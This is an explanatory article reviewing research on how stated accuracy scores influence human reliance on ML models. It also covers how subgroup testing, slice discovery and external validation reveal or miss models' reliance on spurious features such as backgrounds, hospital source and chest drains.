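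The researchers measured how often participants' final answers agreed with the model's, and how often participants switched to the model's answer after first disagreeing with it. Switching is more relevant here because disagreement gives a user a reason to check. The table gives effect sizes as η², the share of the variation between participants that the stated accuracy accounts for.

| Measure | η² before the feedback | η² after the feedback |
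|---|---|---|
| Final agreement with the model | 0.036 | 0.007 |
| Switching to the model's answer | 0.061 | 0.014 |
| Self-reported trust | 0.049 | 0.008 |

Before the feedback, the stated accuracy explained a modest share of the variation in switching, about 6%. Participants who read that the model was 90% or 95% accurate followed it more often than the others, although its predictions were the same for everyone. Offering half the participants a ten-cent bonus for each correct answer made no detectable difference.

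The feedback weakened the effect but did not remove it. The gaps between the groups shrank less than the η² values in the table suggest, because η² depends on squared differences. If the spread between participants stayed the same, the gaps fell to a little under half their earlier size. Participants had good reason to keep giving the stated figure some weight. A model that is right 90% of the time will make at least four errors in twenty answers about 13% of the time, so 80% on twenty dates is weak evidence against a figure based on 500.

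In every group, participants agreed with the model more often after the feedback than before it, even those who had read that it was 90% or 95% accurate and had just learned that it had scored only 80%. An exploratory analysis suggests that people compared the model's result with their own. Only 68 of the 1,994 participants had done as well as the model, so most had good reason to follow it more, even where it fell short of its stated accuracy.

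Two further experiments varied the accuracy that participants observed. In one, with 757 people, the model got either 55% or 100% of the first twenty dates right, and its stated accuracy was 60% or 90%. The stated accuracy still affected how often participants followed the model after they had seen it get 100% right, but had no detectable effect after they had seen it get 55% right. The other experiment, with 1,042 people, used a wider gap between the stated accuracies, 50% and 90%, and found an effect even after a result of 55%. Poor results can therefore weaken the influence of a high stated accuracy, but may not eliminate it.

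These experiments measured how readily people gave up their own answers, which is related to checking but not the same. Participants could not look anything up, and people who can't tell which of a model's answers are wrong are usually right to follow it if it is more accurate than they are.

People may also respond simply to being shown an accuracy score. In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, Lai and Tan (2019) asked people to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. Without help, they were right 51.1% of the time, no better than guessing. When they saw the predictions of a model that was 87% accurate, they were right 61.9% of the time. When the screen also stated the model's accuracy, they were right 74.6% of the time.

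Lai and Tan then replaced the 87% with false accuracy figures of 70%, 60% and 50%, and people followed the model only slightly less often. Even with a stated accuracy of 50%, which is no better than guessing because half the reviews were genuine, they followed it significantly more often than when they saw no figure.

The speed-dating results do not fit this pattern. Participants who read an accuracy of 60% or 70% behaved much like those who read no figure, and almost all the significant differences were between these three groups and the two that read 90% or 95%. This may be because the speed-dating participants gave their own answer before they saw the model's, while those judging reviews saw the review and the prediction together. The tasks also differed, so the comparison cannot establish that this is the reason.

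A stated accuracy can also draw attention away from more useful information. Yin and colleagues cite an experiment by Kennedy and others in which people chose between models for predicting whether offenders would reoffend. The choices depended most on the size of the training data, the source of the algorithm and the stated accuracy. People less often considered how relevant the training data were, though a buyer would need to consider this to suspect a problem like the grass.

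### Confidence and explanations

Many systems also show a confidence score with each answer. Rechkemmer and Yin (2022), in *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, repeated the speed-dating task with 1,224 people and varied the model's confidence, its stated accuracy and its accuracy on the first twenty dates. The table shows the effects during the last twenty dates as Cohen's d, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

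| Measure | Confidence of 0.8 to 1, not 0.5 to 0.8 | Stated accuracy of 90%, not 60% | Observed accuracy of 95%, not 55% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that the model's answers were correct | 0.56 | 0.27 | 0.45 |
| Final agreement with the model | no clear effect | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Switching to the model's answer | no clear effect | 0.19 | 0.75 |
| Self-reported trust | no clear effect | 0.10 (uncertain) | 0.77 |

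High confidence scores made people think the model's answers were more likely to be correct, but did not reliably make them follow the model more. Rechkemmer and Yin suggest that people may treat accuracy as a fact and confidence as an estimate. They also think participants may have used the confidence score as a starting point when asked for their own estimate, since both were numbers between 0 and 1.

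Each participant saw either only high scores or only low ones, so this experiment does not show whether people check a model's least confident answers more carefully. Rechkemmer and Yin cite earlier work in which people trusted a model more on its more confident answers. With the blurred cow photographs, trusting confident answers more would help only if the model used the outline as well as the grass.

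Explanations seem to affect trust less than accuracy does. In *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019) had participants classify 15 tweets as offensive or not, then classify them again while seeing a model's answers. Participants were not told the model's accuracy and had to form their own impression of it. Some also saw four highlighted words in each tweet, which were either the words that had determined the model's answer or words picked at random. The table gives average self-reported trust for the 286 valid participants.

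| Model's accuracy | No highlighting | Words that determined the answer | Random words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 3.0 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| 76% | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| 3% | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.0 |

Random highlighting lowered trust in the 76% model. With the 97% model, people reported the same trust whether the highlighted words had determined its answers or had nothing to do with them. This is what we would expect if people look less closely at the reasons for an answer when the answers are nearly always right.

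The participants' behaviour was less clear. When the 97%-accurate model was wrong and a participant had been right, the participant switched to the wrong answer 36% of the time with genuine highlighting, 17% with random highlighting and 6% with none. But each participant had at most about one chance to switch this way because the model was so rarely wrong, and each group had only about 30 people. Papenmeier and colleagues call the results of this measure ambiguous.

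### Do users notice a systematic fault?

A low score on twenty answers is easy to notice, but a spurious feature is harder to notice because the user has to see what the errors have in common. In 2023, Sarah Jabbour and other researchers at the University of Michigan published an experiment on this with 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The university's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes how they deliberately trained some models to be biased, including one that gave a high probability of pneumonia if the patient was 80 or older.

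In one study, clinicians had to find the cause of each patient's respiratory failure. They judged two cases without a model and six with a model's estimates, and in three of those six the model was biased. They were right 73% of the time without a model. An ordinary model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, while the biased models lowered it by 11.3.

Half the clinicians also saw saliency maps, which were coloured heatmaps laid over the X-rays. For the biased pneumonia model, the maps highlighted areas such as bone, which shows a patient's age, rather than the lungs. Accuracy with the biased models still fell by 9.1 points. The two groups differed by about two points, which could be due to chance. According to Jabbour, a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating, which may be hard with a coloured patch on an X-ray.

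The experiment shows that trained people can follow a model with a systematic fault even when they have the patient's X-ray, symptoms and test results. The clinicians did not follow the biased models blindly, since they were still right about 62% of the time. Three cases are very few for spotting a pattern, and nobody told the clinicians which diagnoses were correct. The experiment also did not vary a stated accuracy, so it can't show that a high score makes a fault harder to notice.

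People can also recognise individual errors without recognising the pattern. Papenmeier and colleagues made their 3% model by training the 97% model on reversed labels. It nearly always gave the opposite of the correct answer, so anyone who noticed could have reversed its answers and been right 97% of the time. Participants rated it as much less predictable than the 97% model, although both were equally regular. Some may have taken "predictable" to mean "reliable", but judging by the ratings, people seem to have paid more attention to how often the model was wrong than to the pattern in its errors.

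In *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters*, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026) built a fault closer to a spurious feature into a classifier that sorted textbook passages into history and computer science. They reversed its weights for "hardware", "instruction" and "architecture", so that these words counted towards history. Participants saw each answer alongside the five words that had contributed most to it.

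The classifier was right about 80% of the passages in each of three rounds, but participants thought it was improving. In an experiment with 144 people, the average estimate of its accuracy rose with each round. In a repeat with 94 people and the rounds in varying orders, participants estimated higher accuracy in the third round than in the first and rated the five words as more relevant. This happened even among participants who gave no feedback and had no reason to think the classifier was learning.

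The researchers excluded anyone who failed to recognise at least 75% of the classifier's errors. The remaining participants could therefore see that particular answers were wrong, yet their overall impression of the classifier still became more favourable. The ratings do not show whether anyone noticed the three words. The classifier also had other weaknesses, because it had not been trained on the later chapters of the books.

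### Why conflicting cases rarely attract attention

The simplest reason users miss the pattern in a model's errors is that the errors are infrequent. If a user tries the grass detector, which is 95% accurate, on twenty photographs from the usual source, it has a 36% chance of getting them all right and a 38% chance of making exactly one mistake. About three users in four will therefore see at most one error, and a single misclassified photograph of a cow on a beach does not show that the beach was the problem. Collecting three errors would take 60 photographs on average, and the user would have to remember the earlier ones.

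Even regular feedback may not help users decide which answers to check. In the speed-dating experiments, participants learned the model's overall accuracy on twenty dates but not which answers were wrong. They could use this average to judge whether the model was good enough to follow, but it hides a weak subgroup just as the original score does.

People who use a model at work may learn the correct answer late or never. A radiologist who accepts a model's finding of "no pneumonia" and sends the patient home may not hear that the patient later went to another hospital. If users check only the answers they doubt, they will also miss errors that look plausible, and the model will seem more accurate than it is.

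The model may also fail where its users are least able to judge. Conflicting cases are often unusual for both people and models, and a person who relies on the same cue as the model will make the same mistake. A clinician who expects pneumonia in very old patients may be convinced by a model that predicts it for everyone over 80. People who get no information about a model's performance tend to judge it by how often it agrees with them, as Rechkemmer and Yin point out, so a shared mistake counts in the model's favour.

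The first version of Epic's sepsis model produced a score that partly reflected clinicians' suspicions, so its alerts would often have agreed with what the staff already thought. A clinician could easily have taken that agreement as a sign that the model was good at recognising sepsis.

A high score can contribute to automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated system's output without checking it properly. Each check seems less worthwhile, so people check less and see fewer of the errors that might change their minds.

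### Do people lose trust once they see errors?

Some evidence also suggests that people trust algorithms too little. Yin and colleagues cite experiments by Dzindolet and others and by Dietvorst and others in which people stopped trusting an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even though it did better than people. This reaction is called algorithm aversion. Rechkemmer and Yin cite a related finding that correct decisions do not fully restore the trust lost through an equal number of wrong ones. If people generally reacted this way, a high score would not keep them trusting a faulty model for long.

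People who have to correct a model might be especially likely to lose trust in it. Honeycutt and colleagues tested this with 107 people and a simulated system that drew boxes around human faces in photographs. Some participants only said whether the system was right, while others also had to delete or redraw its boxes. The system stayed 80% accurate, but on average participants thought it was less accurate in the third round than in the first.

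The paper's abstract reports that giving corrections lowered trust and perceived accuracy, but the experiment supports this only weakly. The two groups' trust ratings did not differ significantly, and the difference in perceived accuracy was borderline (p = 0.050). The people who redrew boxes did think the system had changed more for the worse. An earlier study by the same researchers, which supplied part of the data for this one, provides clearer evidence of lower trust.

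Correcting the classifier had no such effect in the textbook experiments. Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that this is because a missed face is plainly an error, whereas people can disagree about which words best identify a history book. That seems plausible, but the experiments also differed in material, number of examples and how participants gave feedback. The explanation is also incomplete, because participants had to recognise clear errors in the textbook task too.

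What people saw helps reconcile the two bodies of evidence. People develop algorithm aversion when they see an algorithm make mistakes. Yin and colleagues' participants saw only a summary, which showed most of them that their own result was worse, and the clinicians who saw the biased models received no feedback, so neither group had much opportunity to develop an aversion.

A model that relies on a spurious feature can therefore receive too much trust from some users and too little from others. The farmer who keeps his cows on sand sees the grass detector fail on all of them and will soon stop using it. A company that buys it for hundreds of farms, mostly with pasture, sees 95% accuracy and may treat his complaint as an exception. A third farmer, whose cows are on grass, may give up on the detector after an unlucky run of errors, although it would serve him well. Losing trust after an error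 protects the users who see the error, but it doesn't reveal the cause.

### What can reduce overreliance?

Some remedies aim to make the accuracy figure easier to understand. When Lai and Tan added to the 50% figure that the model "is correct 5 out of 10 times", people followed the model about 10% less often, which was about as often as people who had seen no figure. But Lai and Tan had invented the 50%. The model was 87% accurate, so following it less made people's answers about 7% less accurate. The wording helped people act on the number they saw, which is an improvement only if the number is right for the cases they are judging. Telling users that the grass detector is right 19 times out of 20 would not help them find the case it gets wrong.

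Another proposal is to have people decide before they see the model's output. Yin and colleagues recommend this so that people can learn how good they are at the task and compare themselves with the model. All their participants answered first, so the study did not compare this order with showing the output first. A stated accuracy of 90% or 95% still made participants switch answers more often, so deciding first does not remove the influence of a high score. The contrast with Lai and Tan's results hints that it may reduce that influence, but measuring by how much would require an experiment that varies the order within one task.

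Deciding first may also help by leaving a record of disagreements. Someone who can recognise cows and sorts 200 photographs before seeing the grass detector's answers will disagree with it about ten times. Each of those photographs will show either a cow without grass or grass without a cow. The errors are easy to dismiss one at a time, but the pattern would be much easier to see with the photographs side by side. This works only if the person is right where the model is wrong, so it would be less useful for diagnoses that clinicians find difficult. Rechkemmer and Yin warn that people who answer first may trust a model too much simply because it often agrees with them.

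In a second experiment by Dietvorst and others, cited by Yin and colleagues, people relied more on an algorithm if they could make minor changes to its predictions. Allowing such changes is useful when people avoid an accurate model without good reason, but it could increase overreliance on a faulty one.

A more direct remedy is to replace the single score with more specific information. Yin and colleagues suggest giving users a summary of the model's training and test data, so that they can judge where its stated accuracy is likely to hold. The guide *From Algorithm to Bedside* advises clinicians to ask whether a study included patients like theirs, how the model performed in subgroups and what happens when it is wrong. Neither work measures whether this information changes what people check. The experiment by Kennedy and others gives some reason to doubt that it does, because participants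 often paid little attention to whether the training data was relevant.

The choice of subgroups would matter too. The grass detector is 95% accurate both on photographs with grass and on those without it, so a display that split the score by background would look reassuring. The fault appears only when the display separates cows on grass from cows elsewhere, because accuracy is 100% for the first group and zero for the second. That would be enough for the farmer with the sand, who knows that his photographs show cows. Someone sorting a mixed collection would know that the detector misses cows that aren't on grass, but would still have to look at every photograph without grass to find them.

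## What does testing by subgroup find, and what does it miss?

A subgroup test for a suspected spurious feature has to split the data by label as well as by feature. Splitting by feature alone would not reveal the grass detector's reliance on grass, because the detector is 95% accurate both on and off grass. The tester measures accuracy for each combination of label and feature and reports the lowest figure as the worst-group accuracy. The cow photographs form four groups: cows on grass, cows elsewhere, grass without cows, and neither cows nor grass.

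The standard dataset for testing by subgroup is Waterbirds, the bird pictures used in the experiments on retraining the last layer. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) made it by placing birds from photographs on new backgrounds, as described in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. Only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures, or 1.2%, show a waterbird on land.

They trained the same network in several ways:

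| Training | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.3% | 60.0% |
| Ordinary, with a strong penalty on large weights | 95.7% | 21.3% |
| Ordinary, stopped early | 93.8% | 6.7% |
| On the worst group's error, stopped early | 93.2% | 86.0% |

The last two models have almost the same average accuracy, but the one with the slightly higher average gets 93% of its worst subgroup wrong. Stopping training early or penalising large weights keeps a network from fitting every training picture, and ordinary training then leaves the rare pictures misclassified, because they affect the average least. Without these limits, the network classified every training picture correctly, so a subgroup test on the training data would have found no errors.

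In *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026) repeated the ordinary training and got a worst-group accuracy of 69.1%. Their average was only 84.1%, probably because it gives more weight to conflicting cases than Sagawa and colleagues' average, which assumes the training proportions, where such cases are rare. Both teams used ResNet-50, an image network that was already standard in 2019, so the new figure confirms the old result but is little evidence about current models.

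In the preprint *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision–Language Models*, Kale and Bajwa (2026), two independent researchers, tested newer models that answer questions about images. They asked the models whether a chest X-ray showed one of seven findings, using 432 X-rays with each finding and 432 without it, so guessing would score 50%. One finding was pneumothorax, in which air around a lung makes it collapse.

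| Model | Overall accuracy | Pneumothorax cases detected | Best detection rate for any finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-4B | 69.8% | 37.7% | 94.7% |
| Lingshu-7B | 62.0% | 67.1% | 70.1% |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B | 53.4% | 0% | 64.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 51.8% | 0% | 40.0% |

MedGemma detected atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, in 94.7% of the X-rays that showed it, but also reported it in about 68% of those that didn't. A table showing only detection rates would have made atelectasis look like the condition the model identified best.

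HuatuoGPT and Qwen also detected none of 432 pneumothoraces in a second collection, in which radiologists had outlined each one. Both models scored barely above chance overall, which was already reason enough not to trust them, so this result only partly supports Kale and Bajwa's claim that overall accuracy hides the failure. The comparison between MedGemma and Lingshu supports it better, because the model with the higher overall accuracy missed far more pneumothoraces.

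The two failing models do not seem to have relied on a spurious feature. Kale and Bajwa detected pneumothorax by applying a simple classifier to the models' internal activations, so the models had some information about it that did not affect their answers. Low accuracy in one cell shows where a model fails, but finding the cause takes another test.

### How many cases does a subgroup need?

If a model has accuracy a on n cases, the usual 95% margin of error is

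1.96 × √(a(1 − a)/n)

If a model scores 60% on 50 cases from a subgroup, the margin of error is about 14 points, so its true accuracy could be from 46% to 74%. With 1,000 cases, the margin is about 3 points. If the subgroup makes up 5% of the data, a random sample would need 20,000 cases to include 1,000 from the subgroup. For a subgroup as rare as waterbirds on land, it would need more than 85,000.

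Looking for the rare cases directly is more efficient. Kale and Bajwa drew 72 X-rays for each of the 84 combinations of sex, age band, finding and label. Because every demographic group had the same mix of findings, a difference in results between men and women could not come from one group having more of the difficult findings. But a collection may not contain enough rare cases. Theirs had 112,120 X-rays but only five of men aged 80 or over with pneumonia, so they dropped pneumonia from the test. They also merged patients over 80 with those aged 60 to 80, so the merged group's average could hide a fault affecting only the oldest patients.

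Each additional yes-or-no feature doubles the number of subgroups. Four such features and two labels make 32 subgroups, so a test set of 1,000 photographs has an average of about 31 photographs in each.

Testing more subgroups also produces more false alarms. Suppose a model is equally accurate on every subgroup, and each subgroup's test has a 5% chance of wrongly showing a difference. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, with 20 subgroups. With 84 subgroups, the chance is 99%, and the expected number of false alarms is about four.

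A common remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% significance level by the number of tests. With 84 cells of 72 cases each, this widens the margin of error at 60% accuracy from 11 points to 20. The correction prevents most false alarms, but it makes a real weakness of 10 or 15 points easy to miss.

Worst-group accuracy is vulnerable to the same problem because it is the lowest of several noisy numbers. If a model is 80% accurate on each of 20 subgroups and the tester has 50 cases from each, the lowest measured accuracy will be about 69% on average. The tester can check by collecting new cases from the subgroup that came out worst and measuring again. If the low figure was bad luck, it will probably rise towards 80%. (Chance is not a plausible explanation for detecting none of 432 pneumothoraces.)

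### Subgroups nobody has labelled

Testers can compare only the subgroups they can identify. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) uses "hidden stratification" to mean important differences between cases that share a label. The paper examines a network that detected pneumothorax with an AUROC of 0.87 in the collection that Kale and Bajwa later used. A radiologist who reviewed the network's errors noticed that many of the missed cases had no chest drain, a tube that lets the trapped air out.

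The radiologist then labelled the test set for drains. About 80% of the pneumothorax cases had one, so those patients were already being treated. The AUROC was 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without. When the network reported a pneumothorax, it was right 90% of the time with a drain and 60% without. It did worse on untreated patients, who may die if nobody notices the condition.

The three AUROCs are not quite consistent. If all of them had been calculated using the same X-rays without pneumothorax, the overall AUROC would be the weighted average of the other two, 0.8 × 0.94 + 0.2 × 0.77 = 0.91, so the comparisons must have differed in some way. But the main result does not depend on this one dataset, because *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) reports a similar gap on CheXpert, another collection of chest X-rays, with AUROCs of 0.85 with drains and 0.77 without.

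Looking through errors works only if the reviewer recognises a pattern, and a rare subgroup may produce too few errors to show one. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also tried listing the relevant subgroups in advance. They tested a hip fracture detection network with an AUROC of 0.994 on fractures that a radiologist had sorted by location and appearance. The network detected 98.1% of all fractures but only 90.0% of the subtle ones. Only 38 fractures were subtle, so it missed about four of them, although the researchers found the difference statistically significant. Listing subgroups in advance can reveal such weaknesses even when nobody has noticed a pattern in the errors, but the list includes only the subgroups its author thought of.

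An unlabelled feature can also cause a gap between labelled subgroups. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) compared pneumothorax detection in men and women on CheXpert and found a significant difference in AUROC. The proportion of patients with chest drains also differed by sex. Once the same proportion of men and women in the test set had drains, the difference was no longer significant. This suggests that drains caused much of the gap, though it does not prove that no gap remained. A hospital that tried to close the original gap by collecting more X-rays of the disadvantaged sex might have left this cause in place.

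### Can a program find the subgroups?

Slice discovery methods search for groups of similar examples on which a model often fails. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried a simple version, clustering the pneumothorax cases by the network's internal features and comparing the clusters' error rates. In the cluster with more errors, 17% of patients had a drain, compared with 84% in the cluster with fewer errors. On bone X-rays, the same method did not separate the subgroups they already knew about.

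Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, describe a more elaborate method. It starts with a separate network, trained on images and their captions, which turns each image into a list of numbers so that images with similar content have similar lists. The method then looks for clusters of images that are alike in content, in their correct label and in the model's answer. For an image with numbers z, label y and model answer ŷ, the fit to cluster S depends on

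P(S) × P(z | S) × P(y | S)^γ × P(ŷ | S)^γ

A larger γ makes the errors within a cluster more alike but its images less alike. Finally, the method picks a phrase, such as "skies without birds", whose numbers are close to the cluster's average.

To measure how often Domino finds weak subgroups, Eyuboglu and colleagues set up 1,235 tests, each with a known weak subgroup. In some tests the subgroup was rare, in some it had many wrong labels, and in some a correlation between the label and another feature did not hold within it. Domino found the subgroup in 36% of the tests, while earlier methods found it in at most 23%.

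Domino's clustering was worse at finding subgroups that broke a correlation than sorting the images by label and model answer. The grass detector suggests a possible reason. It misses a cow exactly when the cow is away from grass, so sorting by type of error already isolates that subgroup, and clustering can only split it up. A person still has to notice what the photographs have in common.

Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, present a newer method that links each image to its nearest neighbours and searches for a set with both high error and many internal links. They compared it with Domino by checking the ten images that each method placed most firmly in its discovered group. When the planted subgroup broke a correlation, 47.4% of the newer method's images belonged to it, compared with 36.2% of Domino's. The newer method reached 61.1% for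 rare subgroups, so it had more trouble with the kind of subgroup that a spurious feature creates. Real tasks may be harder still, since Zhang et al. (2025), in *GH-ESD*, point out that the benchmarks in this field mostly use simplified correlations and a single label per image.

Finding a cluster is useful only if somebody can interpret it correctly. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, showed 15 computer science students groups of photographs in which a model often missed an object, such as a giraffe or broccoli. The students described the kinds of photographs on which they thought the model did badly, such as those of broccoli on pizza. The researchers then measured the model's accuracy on a wider sample of photographs that fitted each description, and counted the description as correct if accuracy was at least 20 points lower than for the object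 in general.

| Source of the photographs | Descriptions that were correct |
|---|---|
| Errors picked at random | 35% |
| PlaneSpot, another slice discovery method | 49% |
| Domino | 73% |

Only Domino was significantly better than randomly chosen errors. How well a description fitted the photographs did not predict whether it was correct. Of the descriptions that matched at least 15 of the 20 photographs in a discovered group, 60% were correct, compared with 61% of descriptions across all discovered groups. For three quarters of the groups, the three students who saw them did not all agree on a description.

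Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, explain how a convincing group of errors can mislead. Suppose a model correctly classifies 90% of photographs of zebras with people. A method that searches for errors may return only the other 10%, and a user would conclude that the model always fails when people are present. The user needs to test the model on all the photographs of zebras with people, as Johnson and colleagues did with their wider samples.

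Other methods first label each image's visible properties, then look for combinations of properties where the model makes many errors. *HiBug2* (2025) does this with labels generated by large models. The labels make the resulting groups easier to describe, but if they omit the relevant property, the method can't name it. *CB-SLICE* (2026) acknowledges that its results may be worse when its labels are noisy or incomplete.

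Some properties are also hard to see or describe. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) examines subtle differences in how a machine takes an X-ray. Training tends to make a network ignore such differences, so clustering by its internal features may not reveal them even if they cause errors. Spurious features should be less of a problem, because a network has to represent a feature to use it. Eyuboglu and colleagues found that clustering by the classifier's own features worked nearly as well as the alternatives for subgroups that broke a correlation, but not for other kinds of subgroup.

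None of these methods can find a fault that causes no errors in the test data. In DeGrave and colleagues' COVID-19 data, the source of each X-ray matched the diagnosis perfectly, so two of the four combinations of source and diagnosis contain no images. A network that recognised only the source would make no errors for a reviewer or a clustering program to examine.

### Repairing a model and choosing among repairs

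Developers who know the subgroups can train on the worst subgroup's average error instead of the overall average, a method Sagawa and colleagues call group DRO. It needs early stopping or a strong weight penalty, because a network that fits every training example has almost no error left in any subgroup. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, worst-group accuracy was 41.1% with or without group DRO. Adding such a limit raised it to as much as 88.3%. Another option is to retrain only the last layer on balanced data, and Izmailov and colleagues reached 97% on Waterbirds this way with a newer network. Both methods require developers to choose training settings. Joshi, Xue and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges and Opportunities in Improving Worst-Group Generalization in Presence of Spurious Features*, trained more than 5,000 models and found that a poor choice could lower worst-group accuracy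 by over 70 points. They chose their own settings using held-out data with subgroup labels. Even repair methods that train without such labels, such as Just Train Twice, often need them to choose settings. Just Train Twice gives extra weight to examples that a first model got wrong. Gourabathina and colleagues list its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds as 86.7% when developers chose the settings with subgroup labels and 71.2% when they chose without, though the two figures come from different implementations. Their own method scored 90.7% with labels and 90.1% without, so the need for labels may be shrinking.

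When developers choose models by worst-group accuracy, it becomes a target and, as Goodhart's law predicts, a less reliable measure. One reason is that a model can score highest by luck. Suppose a developer tests 16 models on 50 cases from the worst subgroup, where each model's true accuracy is 60%. If their errors are independent, the highest-scoring model will appear to be about 72% accurate.

An incomplete list of subgroups is a harder problem, because testing more cases from the listed subgroups would not reveal it. A developer who makes a cow classifier work equally well on and off grass may produce one that relies on fences, and its worst-group accuracy will still look excellent until someone adds fences to the list. Gourabathina and colleagues prove that optimising for the known subgroups does not guarantee good performance on an omitted one and can make performance on it worse.

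In their experiments, an incomplete list of subgroups helped only sometimes. On CheXpert, they used group DRO with labels for race only, then measured accuracy for every combination of race and gender. The lowest accuracy was 69.6%, compared with 41.7% after ordinary training. On records of heart patients, a method called Learning from Failure had a worst-group accuracy of 87.5% when they chose its settings using all the subgroups. When they used only age groups, it fell to 39.7%, compared with 91.1% for ordinary training. Average accuracy fell as well, from 92.6% to 68.9%, so neglect of the omitted subgroups can't be the whole explanation.

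## What does testing on different data find, and what does it miss?

A model that relies on a spurious feature loses accuracy on new data only if the link between that feature and the label has changed. For the blurred cow photographs, let q be the share in which grass agrees with the label, a the share in which the outline does, and f the share of disagreements in which the classifier follows the grass. If the two features are independent given the label, then

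accuracy = f × q + (1 − f) × a

If only q changes, accuracy changes by f times the change in q. In photographs from another region where cows also stand on pasture, q is still 95%, so the grass detector, for which f is 1, is still 95% accurate. An unchanged score may mean that a classifier ignores grass, or only that grass is as good a clue in the new region as in the old one.

A fall in accuracy is also ambiguous. A classifier that always follows the grass loses five points if q drops from 95% to 90%, but one that follows the grass in a tenth of disagreements loses the same five points if q drops from 95% to 45%. Blurrier photographs would lower a, and therefore accuracy, even if the grass stayed the same. It therefore helps to know how the two sources differ. Some of the COVID-19 networks' irrelevant cues still worked in Spain, and the fake-news detector's new topics still came from Reuters,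 so neither test could reveal everything the models relied on.

### Pneumonia in three hospital systems

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) tested whether neural networks for reading X-rays still worked at other hospitals. They knew of no earlier study that had checked this. They trained pneumonia-detection networks on chest X-rays from the clinical centre of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), from Mount Sinai Hospital, or from both. They tested the networks on held-out X-rays from those hospitals and on X-rays from a third hospital system, in Indiana. Pneumonia appeared in 1.2% of the NIH X-rays, 34.2% of those from Mount Sinai and 1.0% of those from Indiana. The table gives the AUROCs.

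| Trained on | Held-out X-rays from the same source | The other training hospital | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.931 | – | 0.815 |

When tested on one hospital's X-rays at a time, the network trained on both hospitals did about as well as the networks trained at a single hospital, scoring 0.733 on the NIH X-rays and 0.805 on the Mount Sinai X-rays. Its much higher score of 0.931 on the combined X-rays comes largely from comparing X-rays from different hospitals. About 92% of the X-rays with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of those without it came from the NIH. If we pick one of each at random, ranking Mount Sinai above the NIH has a 73% chance of placing the X-ray with pneumonia higher. In nearly all the other pairs, both X-rays come from the same hospital and tie. Counting ties as half gives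 an AUROC of about 0.86, and Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 when they ranked the test X-rays by hospital alone.

The network did at least as well in Indiana as within either training hospital, so the fall from 0.931 to 0.815 does not mean that it was worse at recognising pneumonia there. The Indiana test showed that 0.931 was inflated, but scoring the two training hospitals separately would have shown this too, without any new data.

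Zech and colleagues then varied how well a patient's hospital predicted pneumonia. They drew five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and kept the overall rate of pneumonia at 5%. The sets differed only in how the pneumonia cases were split between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at the NIH | AUROC on held-out X-rays | AUROC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
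| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The held-out score rose as the hospital became a better predictor of the diagnosis, while the Indiana scores fell, if they changed at all. Only 39 of the Indiana X-rays showed pneumonia, so each Indiana score has a margin of error of about 0.09, and the differences among them could be due to chance. The gap between the held-out and Indiana scores was statistically significant in all four unbalanced sets and almost zero in the balanced set.

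The shortage of cases also affects the first table. The networks trained at one hospital showed no significant loss in Indiana, but with only 39 positive cases, the test could easily have missed a real loss of 0.05. External results, like subgroup results, are reassuring only if they are based on enough positive cases.

A model trained and tested at one hospital can have the same problem. Another network correctly identified whether each of 6,254 portable X-rays from Mount Sinai came from the emergency department or an inpatient ward. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%), so a pneumonia detector could score higher by recognising the scanner.

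Testing a model at any number of hospitals would miss its reliance on some cues of this kind. Staff take portable X-rays of patients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, probably at nearly every hospital. Zech and colleagues warn that a model could learn to associate portable scanners with pneumonia, keep its accuracy at other hospitals, and still be of little clinical use. The chest drains that helped a network detect pneumothorax are the same sort of cue.

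### Changed proportions or a real loss?

A changed score may mostly reflect changed class proportions, as with the fake-news detector's F1. Some measures can also be misleading, as the NIH network shows. Zech and colleagues set the network's threshold separately for each test so that it caught about 95% of pneumonia cases.

| | At the NIH | At Mount Sinai |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 25.5% | 47.6% |
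| Flagged X-rays that showed pneumonia | 1.5% | 40.1% |
| X-rays without pneumonia that it correctly cleared | 24.7% | 21.2% |
| AUROC | 0.750 | 0.695 |

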